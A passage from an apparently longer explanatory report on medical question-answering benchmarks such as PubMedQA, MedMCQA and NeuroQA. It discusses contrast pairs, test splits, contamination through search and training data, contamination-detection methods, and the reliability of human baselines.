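For example, an expert could pair PubMedQA's statin item with a copy that swaps the two groups' percentages, which changes the correct answer to "no". A model that guesses "yes" or "no" from the question alone would give both items the same answer, so it would get exactly one right.

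The scoring can give credit only when both answers in a pair are correct. A model that ignores the results then scores zero, however well it guesses from the question. Random guessing among three labels scores 1/9, or about 11%. A model that gets 80% of single items right would score 64% on pairs if its errors were independent. Its score could range from 60%, if every error were in a different pair, to 80%, if errors always occurred on both items in a pair.

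Unlike AFLite, this method directly tests whether a model uses the part of the item it is supposed to use. It also doesn't favour wrong labels, because an expert has to work out the correct answer to both versions and so has a good chance to notice a mistake in the original. The main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. An edited abstract has to remain consistent, so changing two percentages may also mean changing patient counts, p-values and several sentences of description. Careless edits could leave new clues, such as a percentage that no longer matches the number of patients.

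The choice of edit also determines which shortcuts the pair can expose. If the expert swaps the percentages and also changes "significantly lower" to "significantly higher", a model that only matches phrases will get both versions right. To test whether models compare the numbers, the pairs would have to come from abstracts that give figures without describing them. PubMedQA's test set has few enough of these for experts to edit by hand.

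## What does a held-out split protect against?

A held-out split, such as PubMedQA's test set, is meant to detect memorisation. A program that had only stored the training questions and their answers would have no stored answer for any test question, so it could do no better than always answering "yes", the most common answer.

A shortcut passes the same check. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 40% of the abstracts and points to the right answer in 90% of those. A program looks for the phrase and, when it is missing, falls back on a guess that is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy is

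0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 69%.

If the builders split the items at random, the phrase is about as common and as reliable in the test half as in the training half, so the program scores about 69% on both. It would score only 53% on papers from a field where the phrase predicts the correct answer half of the time, but a random split doesn't reveal this drop.

In MedNLI, a classifier that had learned only from the training pairs labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly without seeing the premises. Memorising the training pairs could not have helped it, but it could have relied on the doctors' writing habits, which were the same in both splits.

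PubMedQA splits its labelled items at random into 500 for cross-validation and 500 for testing. Each item comes from a different paper, so memorising a training item doesn't directly help with a test item. But both halves have the same mix of labels, so always answering "yes" works equally well on each. The same two annotators also labelled both halves. If they separated "yes" from "maybe" in an unusual way, a model could learn that from the first half and use it to score higher on the second.

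For current language models, even the protection against memorisation is doubtful, because both halves of PubMedQA have been online since 2019. Splitting a public file cannot prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

### The published conclusion

PubMedQA's answers can also leak through the research papers it uses. The dataset omits the conclusion from each abstract, but PubMed still displays it. A model's training data may therefore contain the answers even if its developer deleted every copy of PubMedQA.

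The conclusion can reach a model through training or through a search engine. Search is easier to study because Xiong and colleagues also tested models with a search engine on MIRAGE, their collection of medical questions. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy with the search method BM25 and without PubMedQA's abstracts. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. StatPearls is a reference work for clinicians.

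| Questions | No search | Searching PubMed | Searching StatPearls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 36.0% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| BioASQ (yes/no) | 74.3% | 88.5% | 60.4% |
| MedQA | 65.0% | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55.3% | 55.5% | 54.9% |

Searching PubMed added 30 points on PubMedQA and 14 on BioASQ, where the evidence for the questions is in PubMed, but made almost no difference on the exam questions. The gain therefore seems to come from finding the particular papers behind a question rather than from reading more medicine in general.

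For PubMedQA, the papers being searched include the one each question came from. The library held 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, each stored as a single searchable passage, and Xiong and colleagues describe no step that removes the conclusions. In a later analysis that combined four search methods, the source abstract ranked first for 79.6% of the questions. The source abstract is easy to find because each PubMedQA question is the title of the paper that answers it.

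With search switched on, GPT-3.5 could therefore read the authors' answers to most of the questions. MIRAGE is a reasonable test of finding the right paper among 24 million, which is a useful skill. But the 66.2% doesn't measure reasoning from results, and it isn't comparable with scores from the standard PubMedQA test.

Perhaps surprisingly, GPT-3.5 still got a third of the questions wrong. One reason may be that it received 32 passages for each question. Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy on PubMedQA was already high with a single passage and fell as they added more, since most of the extra passages were irrelevant.

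A model that can search the literature during a test may find the paper a question was based on and read the answer in its conclusion. The tester could delete the whole paper from the search library, but the gold label records what that one paper found, and other papers may disagree, as they do about statins. Deleting only the conclusion is better, because the model then has to find the right abstract and work out the answer from its results. Some answers would still appear in later papers that cite the finding.

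The leak through training is harder to measure. When models answered from the question alone, most scored below 55.2%, so they were evidently not recalling the conclusions of most of these papers. But these low scores don't rule out recall on the standard test. The question is only a title of about 14 words, while the standard test also supplies about 240 words of the abstract, and a model trained on the paper may recall the last sentence more easily when given all the others.

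A direct check would be to give a model the abstract without its conclusion and have it write the conclusion. A word-for-word match of 30 or 40 words would be strong evidence that the model had seen the paper, but a close paraphrase would prove little, because a good reader can infer the conclusion from the rest of the abstract. PubMedQA suits this check because it stores the original conclusion with every item.

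### Splits by annotator and by template

Benchmark builders can also split the items by some property instead of at random, so that the test set differs from the training set in a known way. The table summarises the main options.

| Split | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| By annotator | Learning the habits of particular writers | It needs many annotators |
| By template | Learning a fixed form of question | The result depends on a few templates |
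| By date | Memorising items, until developers train newer models | Experts have to write or check new items regularly |
| Hidden labels | Training on the answer file | Researchers depend on the builders for scores |
| Private items | Training on the questions or the answers | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) recommend splitting by annotator, so that different people write the training and test sets. They studied general datasets in which a few crowd workers had written most of the items. Models did better when given the identity of each item's writer, and they often did worse on items by people who had not contributed to the training set.

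Medical datasets seldom have enough writers to reserve some for the test set. Four clinicians wrote MedNLI, so a test set by one of them would measure how well a model copes with that person's style. Such a split is impossible in PubMedQA because both annotators worked on every item. Holding out writers also protects only against personal habits, not those that the shared instructions encouraged.

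In 2026, BioASQ came close to a split by annotator because new experts wrote most of the questions. Systems became much worse that year at finding the passages the experts had marked.

Splitting by template matters for datasets like emrQA, whose medication subset has about 223,000 questions from only 80 templates. A random split would put practically every template in both the training and test sets, so a model would be tested only on familiar kinds of question. Holding out 16 of the 80 templates for the test would show whether it can handle new ones.

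The drawback is that the test is effectively much smaller than it looks. Those 16 templates would produce about 45,000 questions, but questions from the same template are so similar that a program may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If it answered the questions from 12 of the 16 templates correctly, its score would be about 75%, with a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points. Treating the 45,000 questions as independent would give a margin of less than half a point and greatly understate the uncertainty.

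### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. BioASQ's organisers apply this principle every year by requiring teams to submit their answers before the experts' answers are public. This takes steady work from experts and produces only small batches of questions. The protection doesn't extend to models trained after the answers are published. The 618 BioASQ questions in MIRAGE come from the 2019 to 2023 competitions, so the training data of a model trained today may include all the answers.

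In *BioPulse-QA*, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) tried to make regular renewal easier. They collected 162 documents dated between January 2024 and February 2025: 58 drug labels, 50 clinical trial reports and 54 clinical guidelines. GPT-4o drafted questions and answers, and experts reviewed them, yielding 2,280 items. A model receives the document along with the question. The same process can produce a new set whenever enough new documents appear.

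The dates offer less protection than they seem to. Bhattarai and colleagues give December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for all four models they tested. They also state that the models came out before the documents, which can't be right for all four, since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The protection depends on when a model's training text ends, and outsiders usually have only the developer's word for that date.

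A new document may also contain old facts. One question is about the highest recommended starting dose of the leukaemia drug Iclusig, which is 45 mg once a day. The drug has been on the market since 2012, and earlier versions of its label gave the same starting dose. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out contamination, because medical knowledge builds up over decades and related facts or phrases may have been in the training data.

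A split by date does not remove artefacts. The 2,280 items come from only 42 questions, each applied to 50 or more documents. One is whether a medication is suitable for a 30-year-old adult. The answer must be "yes" for most drugs, so a program that always answered "yes" would do well on that question, however recent the drug label. The best model had an F1 score of 0.98 on the drug-label questions that required some inference, but we cannot tell how impressive that is without a majority baseline.

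Dates can also help to detect contamination. If a model has memorised old exams, its accuracy should drop on exams held after its training ended. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a drop in a test set of 5,236 questions from 14 years of Iranian medical residency exams. It found none on the 2023 and 2024 exams, which were too recent for most of the models to have seen, and concluded that the questions had probably not been in the training data.

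But exams vary in difficulty. Accuracy dipped in 2020 and 2021, and Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues suggest that examiners set harder questions during the COVID-19 pandemic, when students had more time to study. An unusually easy exam could likewise hide a dip, so the steady scores in 2023 and 2024 are reassuring but not conclusive.

Comparing two models on the same exams would deal with much of this problem. Suppose the older model's training ended in 2021 and the newer one's in 2023:

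| | 2020 exam | 2022 exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Newer model | 80% | 81% | +1 |

Only the newer model could have seen the 2022 exam. The older model's loss of 4 points suggests that this exam was harder, so the newer model did about 5 points better than expected. This could be because of contamination or because a stronger model loses less when questions get harder. Distinguishing between these explanations would require several pairs of models.

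The same approach would work for PubMedQA. New questions can be made from any paper with a question as its title and a structured abstract, and researchers publish these all the time. Two annotators could label a set of papers published after a model's training ended, and the difference between the model's scores on this set and on the original test would indicate how much it relied on memory. They would need a lot of papers, because with 500 items in each set and accuracy of around 80%, a gap of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance. A model with search would also need to be blocked from PubMed, since each paper's conclusion is public from the day it appears.

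### Hidden labels and private questions

MedMCQA publishes the 6,150 questions in its test set but withholds the answers. To get a score, developers have to submit their model's answers to a leaderboard. This prevents them from training on the answer file, even by accident.

Hiding the MedMCQA test labels has also led researchers to avoid the test set. Xiong and colleagues used the 4,183 validation questions because those come with answers, and Nananukul and Kejriwal used a sample of 1,000 of them for the same reason. The MedMCQA scores in both studies therefore come from questions whose answers are public. Hiding the labels also gives only limited protection, because the test questions come from real entrance exams and candidates have probably discussed the answers online.

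Keeping the questions private as well is safer. FutureHouse published about 80% of LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research, and held back the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

Outsiders can't check private questions for wrong answers, and they have to trust the owner to run every test fairly. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to its developer's computers, so the owner also has to trust the developer not to keep them. The private fifth of LAB-Bench has about 480 questions, which gives a score a margin of error of up to 4.5 points, so only fairly large differences between public and private scores are informative.

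Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that medical benchmarks combine the two methods by keeping some questions private and releasing new ones on a fixed schedule, with separate scores for questions released after a model's training ended. This would deal with most contamination. But if the same people wrote the public and private questions in the same way, both sets would have the same artefacts.

### Rebuilding questions from their answers

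Most medical benchmarks are already public, so a model may have seen them during training. Because developers seldom disclose their training data, researchers have to look for signs of this exposure in the model's behaviour.

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the four answer options of an exam question and had them write the question. They used the same 2,576 questions as when they withheld the options. Claude Sonnet 5 again judged the results, accepting a question if it tested the same thing as the original. The two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, rebuilt 25.9% and 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%.

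These models were only slightly less accurate on the exam questions they could not rebuild, averaging 81.0% compared with 88.4% on those they could, which suggests that their scores do not depend mainly on memorised questions. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, leaving out every question it could rebuild would lower its score only from 89.6% to 88.0%.

Even the 7.4-point gap is weak evidence of memorisation, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to rebuild. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this by comparing different models on the same question. Models that had rebuilt the question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than models that had not (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43).

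They put more emphasis on the gap doubling to 14.5 points when the models had to answer without the options. But points are a poor measure here, because scores with the options are already close to the maximum. The odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 1.8 times as high for rebuilt questions in both formats.

Further checks suggest that the models mostly inferred the questions. Two AI raters examined 120 successful attempts and agreed that 107 could be worked out from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither rater found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, but this check is less sensitive because the instructions had discouraged invented patient details.

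The researchers therefore also tried a method that doesn't depend on the options. They gave each model the first half of each of 180 longer questions and had it write the second half. One set of instructions named the dataset and requested the exact wording, while the other described the text only as a medical exam question. If a model had memorised the dataset, naming it should have brought the completions closer to the original, but they were equally close with both sets of instructions. Near-exact matches were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the dataset was named and 4 when it was not.

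Shao and colleagues used a similar completion test when they assembled their hard medical questions, with more worrying results. They measured how many characters would have to change to turn a model's completion into the real text. Completions from the OpenAI models they tested were typically only 20% to 25% similar to the original. Those from several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were much closer, and some of these models reproduced over 95% of the characters in questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with medical sections.

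A match that close is hard to explain unless the model has memorized the question. Failure to match is much weaker evidence against memorization, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question. Shao and colleagues therefore describe the method as having high precision but unknown recall. They also found that some moderately high scores on MedMCQA came from standard medical phrases that any informed writer might use.

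PubMedQA's answer options can't be used to test whether a model has memorised the questions, because they are "yes", "no" and "maybe" for every item and so don't identify which of the 500 questions the model should reproduce. Half of a 14-word title is also too little text for a good completion test, so the stored conclusions would be a better target.

### Contamination tests that fail

A contamination test can raise a false alarm, and the best way to check for this is to run the test on a model that can't have seen the data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) did this for four tests and several sets of questions about medical images. Its main control was BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions.

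Xu and colleagues first searched for copies of the benchmark images by comparing each one with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers that many developers use for training. In SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, 19.8% of the images had a suspiciously close match by one measure of similarity and 4.2% by a stricter one. In VQA-RAD, another radiology set, the shares were 4.9% and 0.9%.

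Those percentages mostly reflect overlap in the type of image, not contamination. SLAKE's test set has few distinct images, and the two measures together flagged only 20. Xu and colleagues looked at all 20 and found that at least 19 matched an image of a different patient taken from the same angle, and only one was a possible copy. The models also did not assign noticeably higher probabilities to the correct answers for the flagged images than for the others.

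The second test uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a dataset has no reason to prefer its published order to any other. Xu and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the whole dataset in its published order and in 10,000 random orders. If k of the random orders were at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / 10,001.

On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a large collection of medical image questions, all five medical and general models preferred the published question order (p-values from 0.0001 to 0.0028), but BLIP-2 did not (p = 1.0). Xu and colleagues advise treating this copy as contaminated. It contains only a training split, so developers who trained on it did nothing wrong, but it is unsuitable as a test. The preference could also have arisen without contamination if the file groups similar questions together, because a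 model with medical knowledge might respond to that grouping when BLIP-2 can't.

Grouping caused a false positive on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. One model assigned a higher probability to the published order (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2, a control (p = 0.0016), probably because the file keeps questions about the same slide together. The method found no sign of contamination on VQA-RAD, and on SLAKE only Qwen2.5-VL showed a signal that the controls did not.

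The other two tests failed. The first looked for questions that a model found unusually predictable compared with other models, and the second for questions that models found unusually predictable in common. On SLAKE, the first test flagged about 24% of the questions for two models, which would suggest heavy contamination, but it also flagged 20% for BLIP-2, the control. The two models also had exactly the same 25 questions at the top of their lists, which Xu and colleagues first took as a sign of shared training data. They would have published this false claim without the control, but withdrew it when BLIP-2's list turned out to be similar.

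Researchers can also test such methods on models whose training data is known. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three leading methods to 25 models and compared the verdicts with what the developers had disclosed. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

| Method | What counts as a sign of training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The model finds the suspected items more predictable than similar unseen ones | The two sets may differ for other reasons |
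| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, but a program writes the unseen items | Benchmarks are too small to train a good program |
| CoDeC | Seeing another item from the dataset makes the model less confident | Training and test items get similar scores |

The first method worked well when the two sets of text were truly alike, but badly on real benchmarks. The developers of OLMo 2, a fully documented model, trained it on the training questions of a mathematics benchmark but not on those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. The method flagged all three as training data. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the two false results.

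The method made the opposite mistake on medical exams. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on seven models with extra medical training. It missed the MedQA training questions in all seven and detected the MedMCQA training questions in four. It never wrongly flagged the test questions of either dataset, but it missed so much that a negative result can't establish that a model is uncontaminated.

The second method was less accurate when it had less data. When the program was trained on 2,000 texts, its output was so unnatural that a simple classifier could usually distinguish it from real text, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. Training on nearly the full collections raised this to 23. Few medical benchmarks are close to the size of those collections.

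PubMedQA would be a difficult case for all three methods. Its random split gives two sets of questions that are truly alike, which the first method needs. But that method also needs one set that the model has certainly not seen, and both sets are public. The test set is also too small, since Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison.

They conclude that statistical methods can't yet replace a developer's own record of the training data. For PubMedQA, that record would have to list more than benchmarks, because a developer could truthfully report that no PubMedQA file was in the training data and still have trained the model on all 500 conclusions.

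## What does a human baseline measure?

A human baseline is the score people get on the same items as the models. Benchmark builders use it as evidence that the task can be done and as a mark for models to beat. PubMedQA's human baseline is 78.0%, and eleven systems on its leaderboard have passed it. How impressive that is depends on who the human was and how the builders scored the answers.

### PubMedQA's two human scores

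Jin and colleagues scored the two annotators' original answers against the labels the pair finally settled on. They did not recruit anyone to take the finished test. The table gives the scores for the 500 test items.

| | Saw the conclusion? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Answers that differ from the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | 90.4% | 84.2% | 48 |
| Annotator 2 | No | 78.0% | 72.2% | 110 |

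Models don't see the conclusion either, so they compete with the 78.0%.

When the two annotators gave the same answer, it automatically became the gold label. An annotator could be marked wrong only on items where they disagreed, so both scores depend on how often they disagreed and whose answer prevailed. Suppose two people agree on 70% of the items and settle the rest by discussion. If one of them always prevails, they score 100% and 70%. If each prevails half of the time, they both score 85%, even though their ability to read abstracts hasn't changed.

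In PubMedQA, the discussions mostly favoured annotator 1, who had read the conclusions. The scores also imply that the two annotators initially agreed on between 68.4% and 78.0% of the test items. If every discussion ended with one of the two original answers, they disagreed on 110 + 48 = 158 items. If some ended with a third answer, those items count against both annotators, so there were fewer disagreements. The minimum is 110, the number of items counted against annotator 2.

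A model can't argue for its answers in this way, and neither could a medical student who had no part in the labelling. An equally able outsider would therefore probably have scored less than 78%. Counting the items that the annotators discarded (perhaps as many as 82) as misses would lower annotator 2's score to about 72%.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless call their figures lower bounds on human performance, because groups of annotators did significantly better than individuals on Natural Questions, a general dataset. A panel of doctors might well beat one student on PubMedQA. But the figures are lower bounds only if that advantage outweighs the benefit annotator 2 got from helping to decide the labels, and nobody has measured either effect.

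Different people did the two tasks, so the 12-point gap between the two scores may reflect differences between the annotators as well as the effect of the conclusion. If the annotators had swapped roles halfway through, the builders could have separated the two effects.

### The 1% error estimate

The same two scores are behind the builders' suggestion that as few as 1% of the gold labels may be wrong. They took half of the product of the two error rates:

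½ × 0.22 × 0.096 = 0.011.

If the annotators make mistakes independently, they are both wrong on 0.22 × 0.096, or 2.1%, of the items. A wrong label gets through unnoticed only if they make the same mistake, because different answers lead to a discussion. Each item has two wrong answers, so two wrong annotators choosing at random will match half the time. They would therefore agree on a wrong label for about 1% of the items, or five in the test set.

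The annotators' mistakes are probably not independent, because some abstracts are harder than others. Suppose all the mistakes fall on the hardest third of the items. The annotators' error rates on that third would be 66% and 28.8%, and both would be wrong on 19% of it, or 6.3% of the whole dataset. If half of those shared mistakes match, 3.2% of the labels are wrong, three times the original estimate. If they all match, because the same misleading sentence leads both annotators to the same wrong answer, the figure is 6.3%.

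A deeper problem is that the error rates leave out shared mistakes, which the formula is meant to count. When both annotators make the same mistake, it becomes the gold label and counts as correct for both. They could have shared a misunderstanding on 50 test items, and the estimate would still be 1%.

The estimate also assumes that every discussion ended with the right answer. There were at least 110 discussions about the test items, so if one in ten ended with the wrong answer, that alone would add 2 or 3 percentage points to the error rate. Jin and colleagues wrote only that the error rate "could be as low as 1%", which is best read as the optimistic end of a wide range.

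### Is a four-point lead real?

The top entry on PubMedQA's leaderboard, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, scored 82.0%. It got 410 of the 500 items right, 20 more than annotator 2. Some of that lead may be due to which 500 items happened to be in the test. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one random set of items to another:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/500) = 0.0185,

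or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for annotator 2 therefore runs from 74.4% to 81.6%. The model's standard error is about 1.7 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.85² + 1.72²), or 2.5 points, and the lead of 4 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good test-takers would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time, so the lead is not significant by the usual 5% standard.

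But the scores are not independent, because both come from the same 500 items. If the test happens to contain many difficult abstracts, both scores will be lower. A paired comparison deals with this by ignoring the items that both got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number of items that only the model got right and c the number that only the annotator got right. Then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

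where z is the lead in standard errors. The difference b − c must be 20, but z also depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap:

| Only the model right | Only the annotator right | z |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 70 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.4 |

If the model's and the annotator's mistakes are unrelated, b and c should be about 90 and 70, which gives the same 1.6 as before. If the two tend to get the same abstracts wrong, the 20-item lead is much stronger evidence. The leaderboard lists only totals, but PubMedQA's files include annotator 2's answer to every item, so anyone with a model's individual answers could run this test.

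Even a paired test accounts only for chance in the choice of items, not for differences between people, which can't be estimated from one annotator. The eleven leaderboard entries that beat the human baseline are all compared with the same person's 390 correct answers. If that person was weaker than a typical medical student, all eleven leads are larger than they would be against a typical one.

### Who took the test, and how

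Other medical baselines differ in almost every respect. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) presents a human baseline for PubHealthBench, a set of 8,090 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from UK government guidance on public health. The table compares this baseline with three others and with the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam, which often serves as "human level" on MedQA.

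| Test | People | Time | Help | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | One medical student | Not reported | None beyond the abstract | 78.0% |
| MedEvidence | Three clinicians | About 10 minutes per question | The same studies as the models | 71.7% |
| PubHealthBench | Five non-specialists | About 2 minutes per question | Search engines, but no AI | 88% |
| NeuroQA | Two junior doctors | Not reported | A viewer for brain scans | 48.9% |
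| US licensing exam | None (a pass mark) | Timed exam | None | About 60% |

A pass mark is the minimum score that examiners accept from someone entering the profession, not the score of any actual person or group, and most candidates who pass do better. The pass mark also doesn't carry over exactly to MedQA, whose builders deleted a wrong option from each American question. A candidate who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% on average with five options but 62.5% with four. One advantage of using exam candidates as a comparison group is that they have studied for months and their careers depend on the result, whereas volunteers may not try as hard. The two doctors who scored 27% on questions about the fictional Glianorex said they had mostly guessed.

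For MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues tried to test clinicians under the same constraints as the models. They recruited three who had no connection to the project and an average of four years' experience, in fields such as paediatrics and oncology. Each answered 20 questions and saw only a study's abstract when the models had only the abstract. The clinicians averaged 71.7%, 9 points above the best model, DeepSeek V3. But the margin of error on so few answers is at least 11 points, so their lead could be due to chance.

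The human baseline depends heavily on the scoring method. At least one clinician got each question right, so they must have answered the same questions. Averaging their scores gives 72%. Counting a question as solved if anyone got it right gives 100%. A majority vote would give between 60% and 100%, depending on how the 17 wrong answers were spread over the 20 questions.

The Cochrane reviewers would also score 100%, because their conclusions are the gold labels. When Polzak and colleagues write that models lack scepticism "contrary to human experts", the experts are presumably these reviewers, who had far more than ten minutes per question. The 71.7% is a better guide to how often a busy clinician would agree with them after a quick look at the same studies.

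Harris and colleagues, who work at the UK Health Security Agency, designed their baseline to help judge whether someone with a health question runs a higher risk by asking a chatbot than by searching the web. Five agency employees, none of them trained public health specialists, divided 600 questions among themselves and could search the web for answers. They scored 88%, while GPT-4.5, which could not search, scored 92.5% on the full benchmark. This is a sensible way to compare two sources of advice, though it would be unfair to the model as a test of knowledge. The practical maximum score is about 97%, since reviewers judged about 5.5% of the questions ambiguous or invalid, usually because two of the options were equally good.

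The multiple-choice format weakens the conclusion, because each question came with seven options and a person with a real health question has none to choose from. When the models had to write their own answers, the best model scored 74%, but Harris and colleagues report no human score for that version. The agency's staff are also probably better than most people at finding official guidance, so 88% may be too high for the general public.

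### When doctors do no better than guessing

For NeuroQA's human baseline, Abbasi and colleagues had two doctors in specialist training, one in radiology and one in neurosurgery, answer 100 questions about brain scans. On the 90 questions with fixed options, the doctors scored 46.7% and 51.1%, an average of 48.9%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question, without looking at a scan, scores 49.4%.

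That 49.4% comes from 4,454 questions, of which 58% were yes/no. Of the doctors' 90 questions, 81% were yes/no, and these are easier to guess than questions with four options. If the most-common-answer rule did as well on each format as it does on the larger set, it would score about 54% on the doctors' questions, and random guessing would score 45%. Each doctor's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is hard to tell apart from either of these scores.

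The two doctors' low scores are not enough to conclude that they can't read brain scans. Both identified the type of scan correctly every time. They averaged 42.1% on the questions whose gold labels come from software measurements or clinical tests, which is unsurprising because those labels don't depend on what a doctor can see. But they also averaged only 50.0% on the 62 questions that were supposed to be answerable by looking. On 15 questions about whether a certain finding was present, they gave the same answer 11 times, but one matched the gold label only 5 times and the other only 4.

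The two doctors, who came from different specialties, agreed with each other more than with the answer key. Fifteen questions are too few to prove anything, but this is a reason to check the key. One likely cause is how the builders defined their terms. For questions such as whether the ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain) are enlarged for the patient's age, they used the median of each dataset instead of a clinical threshold. By that rule, about half of a group of healthy people would have enlarged ventricles. A doctor would call most of them normal, and those answers would be marked wrong.

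A model that scored 60% on NeuroQA would therefore not have shown that it reads scans better than doctors, because it might only be better at predicting what the software measured. Abbasi and colleagues intended some questions to test abilities that people lack, which is a legitimate aim, but a human score is not a useful target for those questions. They acknowledge that a baseline from two residents is weak, and propose a study with at least five board-certified specialists and 250 questions.

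### Claims of superhuman performance

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduce sets of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people who took part. Only one report mentioned a time limit.

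Where there is a baseline, it may be a poor one. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked behind the claim that machines had overtaken people at understanding language. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, the best systems were ahead on six. But the comparisons had several faults:

- On nearly every task, people answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered. For one set of yes/no questions, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test.
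- Some human scores were averages and others were majority votes, which tend to be higher.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody had reported it. Badly paid people may not try very hard.
- Some gold labels were wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", yet the recorded answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

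Wrong labels lower human scores more than machine scores. A careful reader is marked wrong on the shower gel question, whereas a system trained on similar items may have learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability, but they also accept that there was no proper evidence that people were still better. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and many would now beat a well-measured human baseline too. Showing this still requires measuring that baseline well, because a stronger model doesn't correct a human score that was too low.

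PubMedQA avoids some of these faults, since annotator 2 and the models answered the same 500 items. But it has a bias in the other direction, because the annotators knew the definition of "maybe" and the instructions given to many models leave it out.

Kang and colleagues showed how much the test conditions affect a human baseline. They put 960 two-option questions about images to 100 people online and to 20 models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they scored 66.9%, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they scored 81.0%, and only 6 models beat them. Whether most of the models were "superhuman" therefore depended on viewing time and question order, which benchmark reports almost never mention. Jin and colleagues, for example, don't say how long annotator 2 spent on each abstract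 in PubMedQA.

Even people with unlimited time may do badly if they can't see what they need. On one set of detailed photographs, the published human score was 99%, but people in this experiment never averaged more than 61%, probably because the photographs were shown at a fixed size that made small objects unreadable.

Kang and colleagues offer a good defence of the rough baselines whose published scores they could not reproduce, which is that the builders only wanted to show that people could solve the tasks. One person who does much better than guessing is enough to show that, and PubMedQA passes this test even without the annotators' discussions. Without seeing the conclusions, annotator 2 gave the same answer as annotator 1 on at least 68.4% of the items before they conferred, while always answering "yes" scores 55.2%. Readers can evidently work out the conclusion from an abstract's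 results much of the time.

One person's correct answers prove that those items can be solved, but that person's score isn't enough to show that a model has overtaken people in general. A specialist, a group or someone with more time might not have made the same mistakes.

### What a sound baseline reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, includes rules for human baselines. Together with the recommendations of Declerck and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues, they suggest that a report should cover the following:

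- *The people.* How many took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and what they were paid. For a test like PubMedQA, it should also state whether they helped to write the labels.
- *The conditions.* How much time, training and instruction people had, which tools they could use, and how all this differed from what the models got.
- *The items.* People and models should answer the same questions in the same format. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options to questions that they had cut to two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.
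- *The scoring.* Whether the figure is an average or a majority vote, how well people agreed with each other, and how large the margin of error is.
- *The individual answers.* With these, other researchers can make paired comparisons, try another scoring method, or find the best and worst performers.

If a human baseline isn't feasible, developers following the standard should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

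PubMedQA could have a much better baseline with a moderate amount of work. Five doctors who had no part in the labelling could read the written definitions of "yes", "no" and "maybe" and then spend two minutes on each abstract. Answering all 500 test items would take each of them about 17 hours. If they divided the items, as the staff did for PubHealthBench, each would need less than three and a half hours, but a low score could then mean either that the doctor was weak or that the abstracts were hard. As a compromise, all five could answer the same 100 items and divide the other 400, which would take about six hours each and show how much doctors differ.

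## How far can the expert labels be trusted?

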